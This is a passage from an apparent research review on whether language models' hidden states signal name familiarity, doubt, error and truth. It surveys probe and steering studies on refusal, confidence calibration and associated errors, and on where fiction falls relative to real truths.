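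When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers become active. They suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "basketball". When the researchers activated the known-name features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the known-answer features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

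The same arrangement can produce made-up answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the features for known names and known answers were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model had no suitable paper to name. When the researchers weakened the known-name and known-answer features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined the same question about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, without any intervention.

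Researchers have not yet found every part of this circuit. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked were large compared with the features' natural strengths. Che and Li's results raise the same difficulty for Gemma.

Refusal is not the default in every model. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which declined to answer 147, all about events after its training cutoff. Nearly every question about post-cutoff events mentioned a year. On obscure questions about earlier events, the model was wrong two-thirds of the time and never declined. Kazei found latents that marked refusals but none that marked made-up answers in general, and concludes that this model tries to answer by default and declines only when something, apparently a recent date, triggers a refusal.

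Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei therefore groups it with Claude and Gemma 2, and suggests that a model's default depends on its post-training. But a model that answers by default could produce the same refusal rate if recent dates reliably triggered refusals, so the rate doesn't identify the circuit behind it.

Kazei's steering experiments also show why researchers should judge the whole reply. Kazei added a refusal direction to Qwen's hidden states for 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. Of the new replies, 97% opened with refusal wording, often "As of", but only 30% were refusals, because the others went on to give an answer. Making the model start with the same words, without changing its hidden states, had much the same result.

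*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found another pattern that differs from Claude's. The study used questions that have no definite answer or lack necessary information. It measured the gap between a model's preference for the most likely word to start an answer and its preference for the most likely word to start an abstention. Typically, about 5% of a model's components strongly influenced this gap. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favoured abstaining acted later, often too weakly to outweigh them. On average, the models still preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions. Amplifying the abstention components a thousandfold left that error largely unchanged, whereas amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions. The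 questions did not depend on unfamiliar names, so these results don't contradict the findings about Claude's circuit, but they show that a default refusal can't explain every failure to abstain.

### A switch or a quantity?

Ferrando and colleagues' method could make a gradual signal look all-or-nothing. They left out names that the model partly knew, and their separation score depends on whether a latent is active but not on how strongly. If familiarity is a matter of degree, it should increase with how often a name appeared in training.

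Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested this with 1,440 Polish names. 1,200 belonged to real athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and 240 were invented. Brzezinka split the real names into ten popularity bands by their page views on Polish Wikipedia, then asked twelve models a short question about each name and read the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer. A linear probe was trained to separate the three most popular bands from the invented names, and then scored all the real names. The probe did not train on the seven less popular bands, so any trend in their scores did not come directly from the labels.

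The table gives the rank correlation between familiarity scores and popularity, which is 1 if the names fall in the same order on both and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Family | Training | Models | Correlation with popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Focused on Polish | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | Extra Polish training on existing models | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 | Multilingual | 2 | 0.09 |
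| Qwen3 | Multilingual | 3 | about 0 to 0.11 |

In the largest Bielik model, the scores rose across the whole range of popularity, as expected of a graded quantity. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since Qwen3's scores stayed near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Training on Polish seems to matter more. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.19, and the PLLuM model built from it scored 0.36. Mistral-NeMo scored 0.10, and its PLLuM descendant scored 0.28.

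The flat results for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 don't show that familiarity is all-or-nothing in those models. Page views on Polish Wikipedia may be a poor measure of how often a name appeared in their training data, and if so, even a gradual signal would look flat. The probe may also have learned partly from the spelling of the names, and a detector of invented-looking spellings would score popular and obscure real names alike. A classifier given only the letter sequences separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the probe on Gemma-4-12B and 0.86 on Qwen3-14B.

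Brzezinka's earlier *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) addressed the look of names more directly, using a measure of how evenly activity spreads across a model's neurons. The measure separated famous names from obscure ones when all the names were real, which supports familiarity as the explanation. But it also separated obscure real names from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models should recognise neither group. Partial familiarity with the obscure names may explain some of this second separation, and the rest probably comes from how the invented names look.

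The language of the question had less influence. In the later study, Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English questions about the same names, and also did the reverse. The probes kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC. When the test names were absent from the probes' training data, probes on the Bielik models still kept at least 98%, but those on the two Gemma-4 models kept only 74% to 93%.

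Steering can turn a gradual change in this signal into a gradual change in the refusal rate. Brzezinka took the average difference between hidden states for 42 famous athletes and those for 84 obscure or invented ones, and added or subtracted it at layer 30 of Gemma-4-12B:

| Names | No steering | Strongest push towards unfamiliar | Push towards familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.24 refused | 1.00 refused | 0.00 refused |
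| Obscure or invented | 0.73 refused | not reported | 0.00 refused |

The refusal rate changed steadily at intermediate steering strengths. When steered towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had never encountered. Steering with random vectors of the same length garbled the text and never produced a refusal.

Brzezinka's pushes were smaller than those of Ferrando and colleagues, at about 13% of the hidden state's length towards familiar and 39% towards unfamiliar, against roughly 200% in the earlier experiment. Brzezinka set them at 8 and 24 times the typical size of the hidden state's 3,840 entries, and dividing by √3,840, about 62, gives these percentages. However, Brzezinka applied the push at every position in the text and estimated the direction from the same athletes used in the test. The experiment shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that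 the model's own judgement of familiarity normally does so.

Of the four models tested for refusals, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models gave 1,600 answers each without declining once, even though probes could read familiarity from their hidden states. Gemma-4's refusals depended on the kind of name as well as its familiarity. It declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split between models when it asked a panel of them about people and projects. Some often replied that they didn't know the name, while others never did and wrote confident biographies instead.

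### A recognised name is not a known fact

A familiarity signal at the end of a name cannot represent whether the statement is true. The hidden state at "Riga" is identical in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" and "The city of Riga is in Estonia", because the country comes later. Even if the model carries the signal forward to the end of the sentence, it still needs information about the country to tell the two statements apart.

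Familiarity is also a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular fact. A model may recognise Karpathy's name and field without being able to recall any of his papers. In the smallest Bielik model, the signal separated famous names from invented ones, but the model did not correctly answer questions about any of 42 famous names. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that only 52% of Llama 3 8B's answers were right even for the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views.

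Strong associations with a familiar name can cause errors. Because Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", a model may give that city as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues found that models produce such errors through much the same internal steps as correct recall. Detectors using Llama's internal signals distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that did not rely on associations with the name.

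Low familiarity with a name suggests only that the model has little stored knowledge for judging the statement. It doesn't make the statement false or "neither". A model can also recognise a name but lack the fact being asked about, and detecting this requires a signal tied to that particular question. Ferrando and colleagues found a possible signal in a separate latent that, when read just before the answer, partly predicts whether the answer will be wrong.

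## Do hidden states reveal doubt, and do they reveal error?

Hidden states reveal doubt better than they reveal error. A probe can often detect that a model is guessing, but it usually misses wrong answers that come from strong associations, because the model produces them in much the same way as right ones. Doubt, missing knowledge and error are different things. A model that has never encountered a name lacks knowledge, yet it may write a biography without hesitating. A model is in doubt when its internal processing substantially supports several answers. An error is a false answer, which a model can give with or without doubt.

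### Doubt that learning would remove

Ren and colleagues' distinction between model uncertainty and data uncertainty, which researchers often call epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, also applies to doubt. More learning would remove a model's doubt about whether Olaus Rudbeck spoke Swedish or Danish, but not its doubt about the next toss of a fair coin, which comes from the question itself.

The model's output probabilities don't separate the two. A common measure of how widely they spread is entropy:

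H = −Σ p log₂ p

A model that gives "Swedish" and "Danish" a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a model that gives "heads" and "tails" 0.5 each.

Early studies found several ways to detect a model's doubt. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models whether their own proposed answers were true, and trained models to predict whether they would know an answer. Large models did fairly well at both. Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) gave models questions that an accompanying text did not answer. The models often answered anyway, although a linear probe could identify such questions from their hidden states. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ, and Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict it from a single run of the model. Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish the two kinds of doubt by using a larger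 model as a stand-in for more learning. If the larger model is confident where the smaller one is uncertain, more learning would probably remove the smaller one's doubt. Linear probes on the smaller model could predict such cases.

Evidence for a separate signal of doubt that comes from ambiguity in the question is weaker. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) tested a direction for ambiguity in Llama 3.3 70B. Steering along it changed the model's calibration only slightly and did not consistently do better than steering along random directions, so there is little reason to think that the unmodified model relies on it when reporting confidence. Training with the ambiguity direction did improve calibration more than training with random ones.

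### A latent for undisclosed facts

Ferrando and colleagues found their uncertainty latent in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model than the Gemma 2 models in which they studied name recognition. They set aside questions the model refused to answer and read its hidden state after the question, just before the reply. For each latent, they compared the average strength before right answers with the average before wrong ones:

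t = (difference between the two averages) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s² is each group's variance and n is its number of answers. A large t means the difference is large relative to the noise. They ranked each latent by its weakest result across types of name, as they had for name recognition.

The top latent predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out questions. In ordinary web text, it was most active on passages about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation or a game whose platforms had not been announced. Latents in the larger Gemma 2 9B similarly separated right from wrong answers.

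In these passages the writer, and perhaps everyone, lacks the fact. The latent may represent a general idea of something being unknown, which the model also applies to gaps in its own knowledge. If so, it doesn't distinguish what the writer doesn't know from what the model doesn't know. Familiarity with the name could also explain part of the AUROC. The questions covered both well-known and obscure names, and models answer correctly more often about well-known ones, so some of the signal may have carried over from the name.

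### Does a probe's score behave like a degree of belief?

A degree of belief should be high for answers a model gives consistently and middling for answers it gives only some of the time, whether or not those answers are correct. Different measures of the same belief should also agree, and new evidence should move them in the same direction.

The best evidence for a graded signal comes from Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, calculated the share that were right, and trained a linear probe to predict that share from the hidden state at the end of the question. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's accuracy, grouped into bins. Questions the model answered correctly half the time therefore tended to score between those it always got right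 and those it always got wrong.

This probe reads the hidden state before any answer exists and estimates the model's chance of answering correctly, so it doesn't test whether a particular claim is true. It could also succeed partly by recognising hard questions, as a teacher can predict which exam questions a class will fail.

If doubtful statements simply fell midway between true and false ones along the truth direction, a linear probe could not pick them out. Linear probes can detect doubt at the end of a question, before the model has answered, which suggests that models have a signal for doubt in addition to one for the truth of a finished statement. But the model may already have settled on a likely answer by then, and these probes distinguish between questions rather than between true and false statements. A direct test would train a doubt probe on finished statements, both true and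 false, then remove the truth direction from the hidden states and check whether the probe still works.

### Stated confidence and internal accuracy

A model's stated confidence is often much higher than its accuracy. Miao and Ungar propose that the model has the information needed for a better estimate but doesn't use it when it reports a number. To test this, they asked the model how likely it was to answer each question correctly, without having it answer, and trained a second probe to predict the confidence it stated. On test questions, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly unrelated. The cosine similarity between their weight vectors stayed below 0.04 in every layer, and two unrelated directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine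 similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative.

Internal accuracy and stated confidence could still be related. If two entries of a hidden state are always equal, a probe with weights (1, 0) and another with weights (0, 1) give identical scores, even though their cosine is zero. The two probes in the study also learned from different prompts, one for an answer and the other for a confidence rating.

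Miao and Ungar used a different method to find the directions and got a different angle between them. They subtracted the average hidden state for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. The most consistent finding across methods is that the two directions are far from identical. The angle between them depends on the prompt and on how the experimenters compute the directions.

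Steering along the confidence direction can change the confidence a model states. On trivia questions, adding the direction to Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state raised its average stated confidence from 48% to 88%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. The vectors added and subtracted were large, each three-quarters of the hidden state's typical length. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set the target for steering, which improved the calibration of stated confidence four- to sevenfold. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also improved calibration by suppressing a direction for overconfidence. In most settings, going beyond moderate suppression brought no further gain or made calibration worse.

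A model's stated confidence may reflect commitment to an answer more than the answer's accuracy. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities did track correctness.

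### Four measures of one conversation

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested whether all these measures change together when a user replies, as they should if they estimate one underlying belief. The test used 200 trivia questions and the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. After the model's first answer, the user asked again, agreed with the answer, or rejected it and supplied either a correct or an incorrect replacement.

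Tran compared four measures: stated confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and a linear probe. Sequence likelihood is the average probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. In P(True), Kadavath and colleagues' measure, the model judges whether its own answer is true. The probe was trained to separate right from wrong first answers and then left unchanged for the rest of the conversation.

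| Measure | Average change when the user asks again | AUROC for right answers, first turn | AUROC after the user pushes a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Sequence likelihood | +0.14 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Hidden-state probe | +0.15 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

On the first turn, the probe ranked answers no better than the two measures based on output probabilities. After the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe became much less accurate, while P(True) stayed as accurate as before.

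The probe's score also rose by 0.38 on answers that were wrong and stayed wrong after the user asked again, while P(True) barely changed. When the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, the probe's score rose by 0.64. Tran concludes that the probe tracks which answer the model keeps rather than whether that answer is true.

Part of the rise on wrong answers is an artefact of the probe's training. The probe had learned from the same questions, so it scored their wrong first answers close to zero, and almost any change would look like an increase. Tran repeated the test on questions the probe had not seen. The rise was still 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, but the result did not replicate in the other four models.

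Even in Qwen2.5-7B, a rise in the probe's score on a wrong answer could reflect belief, because a model could become more convinced of a falsehood. The probe's disagreement with P(True) is harder to explain. At least one of the two measures something other than belief alone, and the experiment can't show which. Repetition alone doesn't explain the rise, since the score also rose when the model replaced one wrong answer with another.

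The model showed some doubt about these errors. When Tran invited it to abstain if it was not confident, it abstained on 94% of the 81 questions it had kept getting wrong, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly twice. Simply asking again for three more turns corrected only two of the 81 answers, and starting a new chat corrected none.

Faulty measurement can also make doubt look absent. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a widely used software library's version of P(True). The library offers the model the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" but reads the probability of the word "True" where the model writes something else. On multiple-choice questions, the quoted question also included an instruction to reply with a letter from A to D. The Qwen3 models often followed that instruction and chose C or D, which were not options in the true-or-false question. On this test,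 the library's scores identified right answers no better than chance, but corrected readings did better.

### Wrong answers that come from associations

Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. A model that names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is wrong, but it draws on a real association between Obama and the city. If the model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and gives "Portland" as her birthplace, its answer depends little on her name.

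To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the name, so that later tokens could not copy information from it. They then measured how much the probabilities of possible answers changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities before and after the block, P and Q, with their average, M:

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

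The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of answers don't overlap. If the block cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1 and the rest moves to one other answer, it is 0.53. If "Portland" drops from 0.3 to 0.2 in the same way, it is 0.01.

The data consisted of 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, but not their birthplaces. A wrong answer counted as "associated" if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise.

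| Answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Wrong, associated | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Wrong, unassociated | 7,381 | 7,655 |

The threshold is high, since an associated error must depend on the name more than a typical correct answer does. Errors with weaker associations count as unassociated. Even so, associated errors made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers. The share was about 29% for the people with the most Wikipedia page views, so these errors matter most on the topics users probably ask about most.

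Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error in turn. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Detector's input | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

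Answer probability and popularity were useless for detecting associated errors. The hidden states did better than chance, so they contained some information about these errors, but too little for reliable detection. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agreed scored 0.62 and 0.84.

The same contrast appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors. The training data paired 1,000 of these questions with refusals and 1,000 questions Llama had answered correctly with the correct answers. On new questions, Llama refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but it refused those that had led to associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When they trained it to refuse questions that had led to associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

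### How much of this follows from the definition?

Some of the evidence is circular because attention to the name defined the split. Correct answers and associated errors both showed a strong flow of information from the name to the answer, but the labelling procedure had selected for that flow. The attention-based detector has the same problem.

The name's hidden state is more independent evidence, because it forms before the blocked step. In Llama's middle layers, this hidden state was about 5% shorter when the model made an unassociated error than when it answered correctly. When the model made an associated error, the length matched that for correct answers. The detector that read the name was also much better at catching unassociated errors than associated ones.

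Results at the last token are less independent of the labelling. Cheang and colleagues did not use that hidden state for labelling, but it receives much of the information that attention copies from the name. They measured how well groups of last-token states separated with the silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Unassociated errors scored 0.40 against correct answers, and associated errors scored 0.002. The overlap between associated errors and correct answers is real and matters for any detector that reads the last token. The scores are weaker evidence about the cause, since unassociated errors were chosen for weak flow from the name and should look different there.

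The counts also affect how to interpret a "correctness direction." A probe trained on Llama's own right and wrong answers would have about five unassociated errors in its training data for every associated one, so it could do well by detecting guesses. Its direction would then mostly represent doubt. This is less likely for a truth probe trained on true and false statements about well-known cities, because the model knows the places in both kinds of statement.

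### When a pattern replaces the fact

A more controlled experiment raises the same concern. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and a university. They tied surnames to particular attributes with strength ρ. At ρ = 0.9, they let the surname determine the attribute nine times out of ten and drew it at random otherwise. They trained small models on texts about some of these people and tested several ways of detecting wrong answers.

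Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information. As ρ rose, all of them weakened sharply, including linear probes on hidden states. The same happened when the researchers taught the profiles to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model. Training models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as ρ rose. Models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

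No probe could fully solve this problem. Suppose two people who are absent from the training data share a surname linked to one city, but that city is the right answer for only one of them. The model will probably name it for both. Their first and middle names are random, so nothing in the model's input indicates which answer is wrong. A probe can detect doubt only where there is some, and here the surname pattern makes the model confident in both answers. Wang and colleagues show, in a theoretical analysis of a simplified setting, that models that generalise well must rely on such patterns. A model that only memorised its examples would make unfamiliar cases easy to detect, but it would hardly generalise.

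In real models nobody controls the strength of these patterns, so Wang and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. They divided the number of articles that mention both the question's entities and those in the model's answer by the number that mention either. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, detectors became less accurate as this overlap grew, and most were barely better than chance in the highest of five overlap groups. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, stated confidence and the consistency of repeated answers both rose with overlap, but the researchers didn't examine hidden states. The overlap measure is rough, because the entities in a question and its correct answer often appear together for good reason.

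### Recognising a name and getting the facts right

In the Polish Bielik models, familiarity was easy to read at every size from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, but reliability depended heavily on size. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of the 42 famous athletes and had another model check them. The number of athletes with five right answers rose from none in the smallest model to 19 in the largest under a strict standard, and from 6 to 33 under one that forgave omissions. The smaller models often identified the athlete correctly but added a title the person had never won.

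Brzezinka looked for a signal of reliability by comparing famous athletes about whom a model answered correctly with those about whom it did not. A linear probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 across the comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group. Several of these scores were no better than those achieved on shuffled labels. The highest came from the largest model, but that comparison included only nine athletes with unreliable answers. These results suggest a weak signal at most, though the groups are too small to rule out a stronger one.

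Semantic entropy seemed to do better, at 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models, but that comparison included all 126 athletes, and the obscure and invented names made the task easier. Larger models also gave more consistent answers about famous athletes, whether or not every detail was right. If a model adds the same false medal every time, its semantic entropy is zero, so the measure misses the error.

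### Do hidden states add anything to the output?

A probe can predict errors without being useful if the question or the answer probabilities already contain the same information. Kazei compared a probe on Qwen3-1.7B with baselines that used features of the prompt, including whether a question was easy, obscure or about recent events. Hidden states improved predictions of correctness by 2.4 percentage points overall and worsened them by 2.5 points on obscure questions, but both differences were within the noise. Kazei points out that a model must represent its own decision to refuse, since it carries that decision out, but need not represent whether its answer matches the world.

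*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) made a stricter comparison by adding hidden states to a detector that already used information from the output. The hidden states added a small amount of information. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, where the detector was already close to perfect, AUROC rose by 0.002 for a Qwen model and 0.004 for a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, which left more room for improvement, it rose by 0.029 and 0.060 respectively.

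Hidden states can be more useful for other tasks than for judging the model's own answers. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on a few dozen known values of an economic statistic, then estimated the others from a language model's hidden states. These estimates were often more accurate than the figures the language model wrote, especially for less common statistics, and this held for models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Hidden states can therefore contain usable information that is missing from the model's text, although the known values helped extract it. The result doesn't show that hidden states also contain a signal that the written figure is wrong.

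### Recall or truth?

The evidence that hidden states represent truth comes mainly from complete statements. Marks and Tegmark's probes separated true from false claims about places equally familiar to the model, and adding the direction they found to the hidden states changed whether the model labeled a statement true. A signal that reflected only how familiar a name was could not produce these results.

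A modified recall account could explain these results: the signal might reflect whether the end of a statement matches what the model would recall. In a sentence about which country Riga is in, "Latvia" matches and "Estonia" doesn't, so the probe would appear to detect truth whenever the model's strongest association was correct. But if a model associates Obama's birth with Chicago, the false statement that he was born there would match, while the true one might not.

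In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) offer evidence against this account. They averaged the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers over 50 questions, then used the resulting direction to choose among the options for new questions. One test was TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers include many misconceptions that people often repeat. For Llama 3.1 8B, choosing by the model's answer probabilities was correct 29% of the time, while choosing by the direction was correct 80% of the time. If the hidden states recorded only the strength of associations, the direction should have favored the popular misconceptions.

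But the direction may reflect how correct TruthfulQA answers are worded, since many are denials of a myth or statements that nobody knows. A direction trained on science questions improved TruthfulQA results by only 5 to 13 points in three smaller models, while one trained on TruthfulQA improved them by 38 to 45. The two directions were also nearly at right angles in four of the five models. Using the science direction to choose among a model's own freely written trivia answers slightly lowered accuracy, from 36.0% to 35.3%, though perfect selection would have raised it to 46.7%.

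On current evidence, recall better explains the signals that predict errors in a model's own answers. It is still unclear whether truth probes on finished statements detect anything beyond a match with recall. Cheang and colleagues' associated errors would make a good test. Experimenters could put the model's wrong answer and the correct one into otherwise identical sentences, then score both with a truth probe trained on other topics. If the probe usually scored the correct sentence higher, the hidden states would contain information about truth that the model had failed to use in its answer. If it usually scored the model's error higher, it would be measuring agreement with the model's associations, and a high score would offer little protection against a widely repeated falsehood.

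## Where do statements about fiction, opinions and undecided questions fall?

Truth probes trained on real facts can distinguish correct statements about a story from incorrect ones, but researchers have not established where fiction as a whole lies relative to real truths and falsehoods. They have directly tested contested political claims once, and seem not to have directly tested statements of taste or claims about the future.

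Fiction is the best-studied and most puzzling case. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is correct in the cartoon and probably familiar to the model, but no such city exists. A truth probe should label the sentence true if it detects agreement with what the model would recall, but not if it detects truth about the real world.

### Relabelling fiction as true

Dies and colleagues used a method they call P-StaT to compare familiar fiction with unfamiliar synthetic statements. They took Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about cities, drugs and words and added fictional ones in the same sentence forms. The fictional cities came from books, films, comics and games, the drugs and diseases from guides to fictional medicine, and the words from Roald Dahl's invented vocabulary and from Dothraki and Na'vi, two languages made up for the screen.

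The method has three steps:

1. Train sAwMIL's "is-true" probe with real truths labelled "true" and everything else labelled "not true".
2. Relabel one group, such as the fictional statements, as "true" and retrain the probe on the same hidden states.
3. Count the real truths that the first probe accepted and the retrained probe rejects.

The result is a rejection rate:

rejection rate = (real truths accepted at first, then rejected) / (real truths accepted at first)

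If the first probe accepts 600 real truths and the second rejects 12 of them, the rate is 0.02. The idea comes from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who argues that a rational belief should persist when the evidence changes slightly. Here, the definition of "true" changes instead of the evidence.

Across 21 models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median rejection rates were below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for drugs and 0.08 for words. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar statements are often more disruptive than familiar ones, but their probe results support this only weakly. Adding up their published counts for all the models gives these rates:

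| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, spelled like real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Synthetic, spelled like fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| All fictional statements | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Only those correct in their story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Drugs were the only topic where synthetic statements disrupted the probe more than fiction did. For cities, fiction disrupted it more, and for words, all five groups disrupted it about equally. Random vectors, which have no meaning, disrupted the probe about as much as the synthetic statements about drugs.

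The pattern also doesn't follow the paper's measure of familiarity, which is the average probability a model gives to the tokens of the names and other key terms in a statement. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, this was 0.167 for fictional cities and 0.022 for synthetic ones, compared with 0.057 for fictional drugs and 0.031 for synthetic ones. If familiarity protected the boundary, the advantage of fiction should have been clearest for cities. The fictional and synthetic city statements also differ in more than familiarity, because many fictional cities are set in real places, such as Quahog in Rhode Island, while the synthetic statements contain two invented names.

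Retraining also made the probes accept more real truths overall. When the first group of synthetic city statements counted as true, the probes stopped accepting 97 real truths but began accepting 461 others. A wider "true" class tends to push the boundary outwards. These counts cover only real truths, not any false statements that the wider boundary also let in.

The results also depend on the probe. With a mean-difference probe, relabelling synthetic statements caused more rejections than relabelling fictional ones on all three topics, as the familiarity account predicts. But relabelling random vectors made the same probe reject 40% to 79% of the real truths it had accepted. Dies and colleagues attribute this instability to the probe's reliance on group averages.

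### The same change made in a prompt

In a second test, Dies and colleagues gave each model a list of statements that the new definition counted as true, asked it to judge real truths, and compared its answers with those it gave without a list. For cities, the median rejection rates were 0.51 and 0.53 with the two synthetic groups, and 0.27 and 0.17 with the two fictional ones. The order of the groups stayed largely the same when the lists were shorter, and when the baseline was a list of real truths instead of no list.

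These rates are far higher than the probe's, but the two tests measure different things. In the probe test, the model's hidden states stay fixed and only the probe's labels change. In the other test, the model reads dozens of strange claims before it answers. Those claims may lead it to answer as if ordinary geography didn't apply, or they may just confuse it. The difference therefore doesn't show that models hold stable beliefs internally while giving unstable answers. Showing that would require applying an unchanged probe to the hidden states after the model has read the claims.

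### An earlier version with larger effects

The paper first appeared in November 2025 as *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. The current, revised version is titled *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, and its figures are the ones to use.

The first version covered 16 models and reported that relabelling synthetic statements changed the probe's classification of 4.8% of real truths about cities, 12.2% about drugs and 40.6% about words. For fictional statements, the highest figure was 8.2%. These percentages count changes in both directions, but rejections alone were also much more common than in the revision. On words, the retrained probes rejected 47% of the real truths accepted before retraining, compared with about 5% in the revised counts. The probe results therefore no longer give much support to the early claim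 that unfamiliar statements severely disrupt a model's internal representation of truth.

In the first version, Dies and colleagues also compared groups of statements without a probe. For each entry of the last token's hidden state, they measured how far one group's values would have to move to match another's, then averaged the distances across entries.

| Distance from real truths | Cities | Drugs | Words |
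|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Synthetic statements | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Fictional statements | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |

This is some evidence that fiction has a region of its own. However, the average weights every entry equally, so the distances could come from narrative style or topic rather than anything related to truth. The measure is also coarse, since it puts synthetic statements close to real ones even though a linear probe can separate them almost perfectly.

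### Why relabelling cannot locate fiction

A low rejection rate means a boundary can move to include fiction without excluding many real truths, but we can't infer from it how an ordinary truth probe would score fiction. The earlier two-dimensional example shows why. True statements centre on (2, 2), false ones centre on (−2, 2), and an ordinary truth probe reads only the first entry. Suppose fiction centres on either (5, −6) or (−5, −6).

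| Centre of fiction | Ordinary probe's score for fiction | A probe that counts fiction as true | Its scores for true, false and fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −6) | 5, so "true" | first entry | 2, −2, 5 |
| (−5, −6) | −5, so "false" | first entry − second entry + 2 | 2, −2, 3 |

The ordinary probe gives fiction opposite labels in the two cases. In both, however, a retrained probe can label fiction as true while still labeling real truths and falsehoods as before, and both would produce a low rejection rate. To find out where fiction falls, experimenters would have to train a probe only on real truths and falsehoods, leave it unchanged, and publish its scores for fictional statements.

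### Truth within a story

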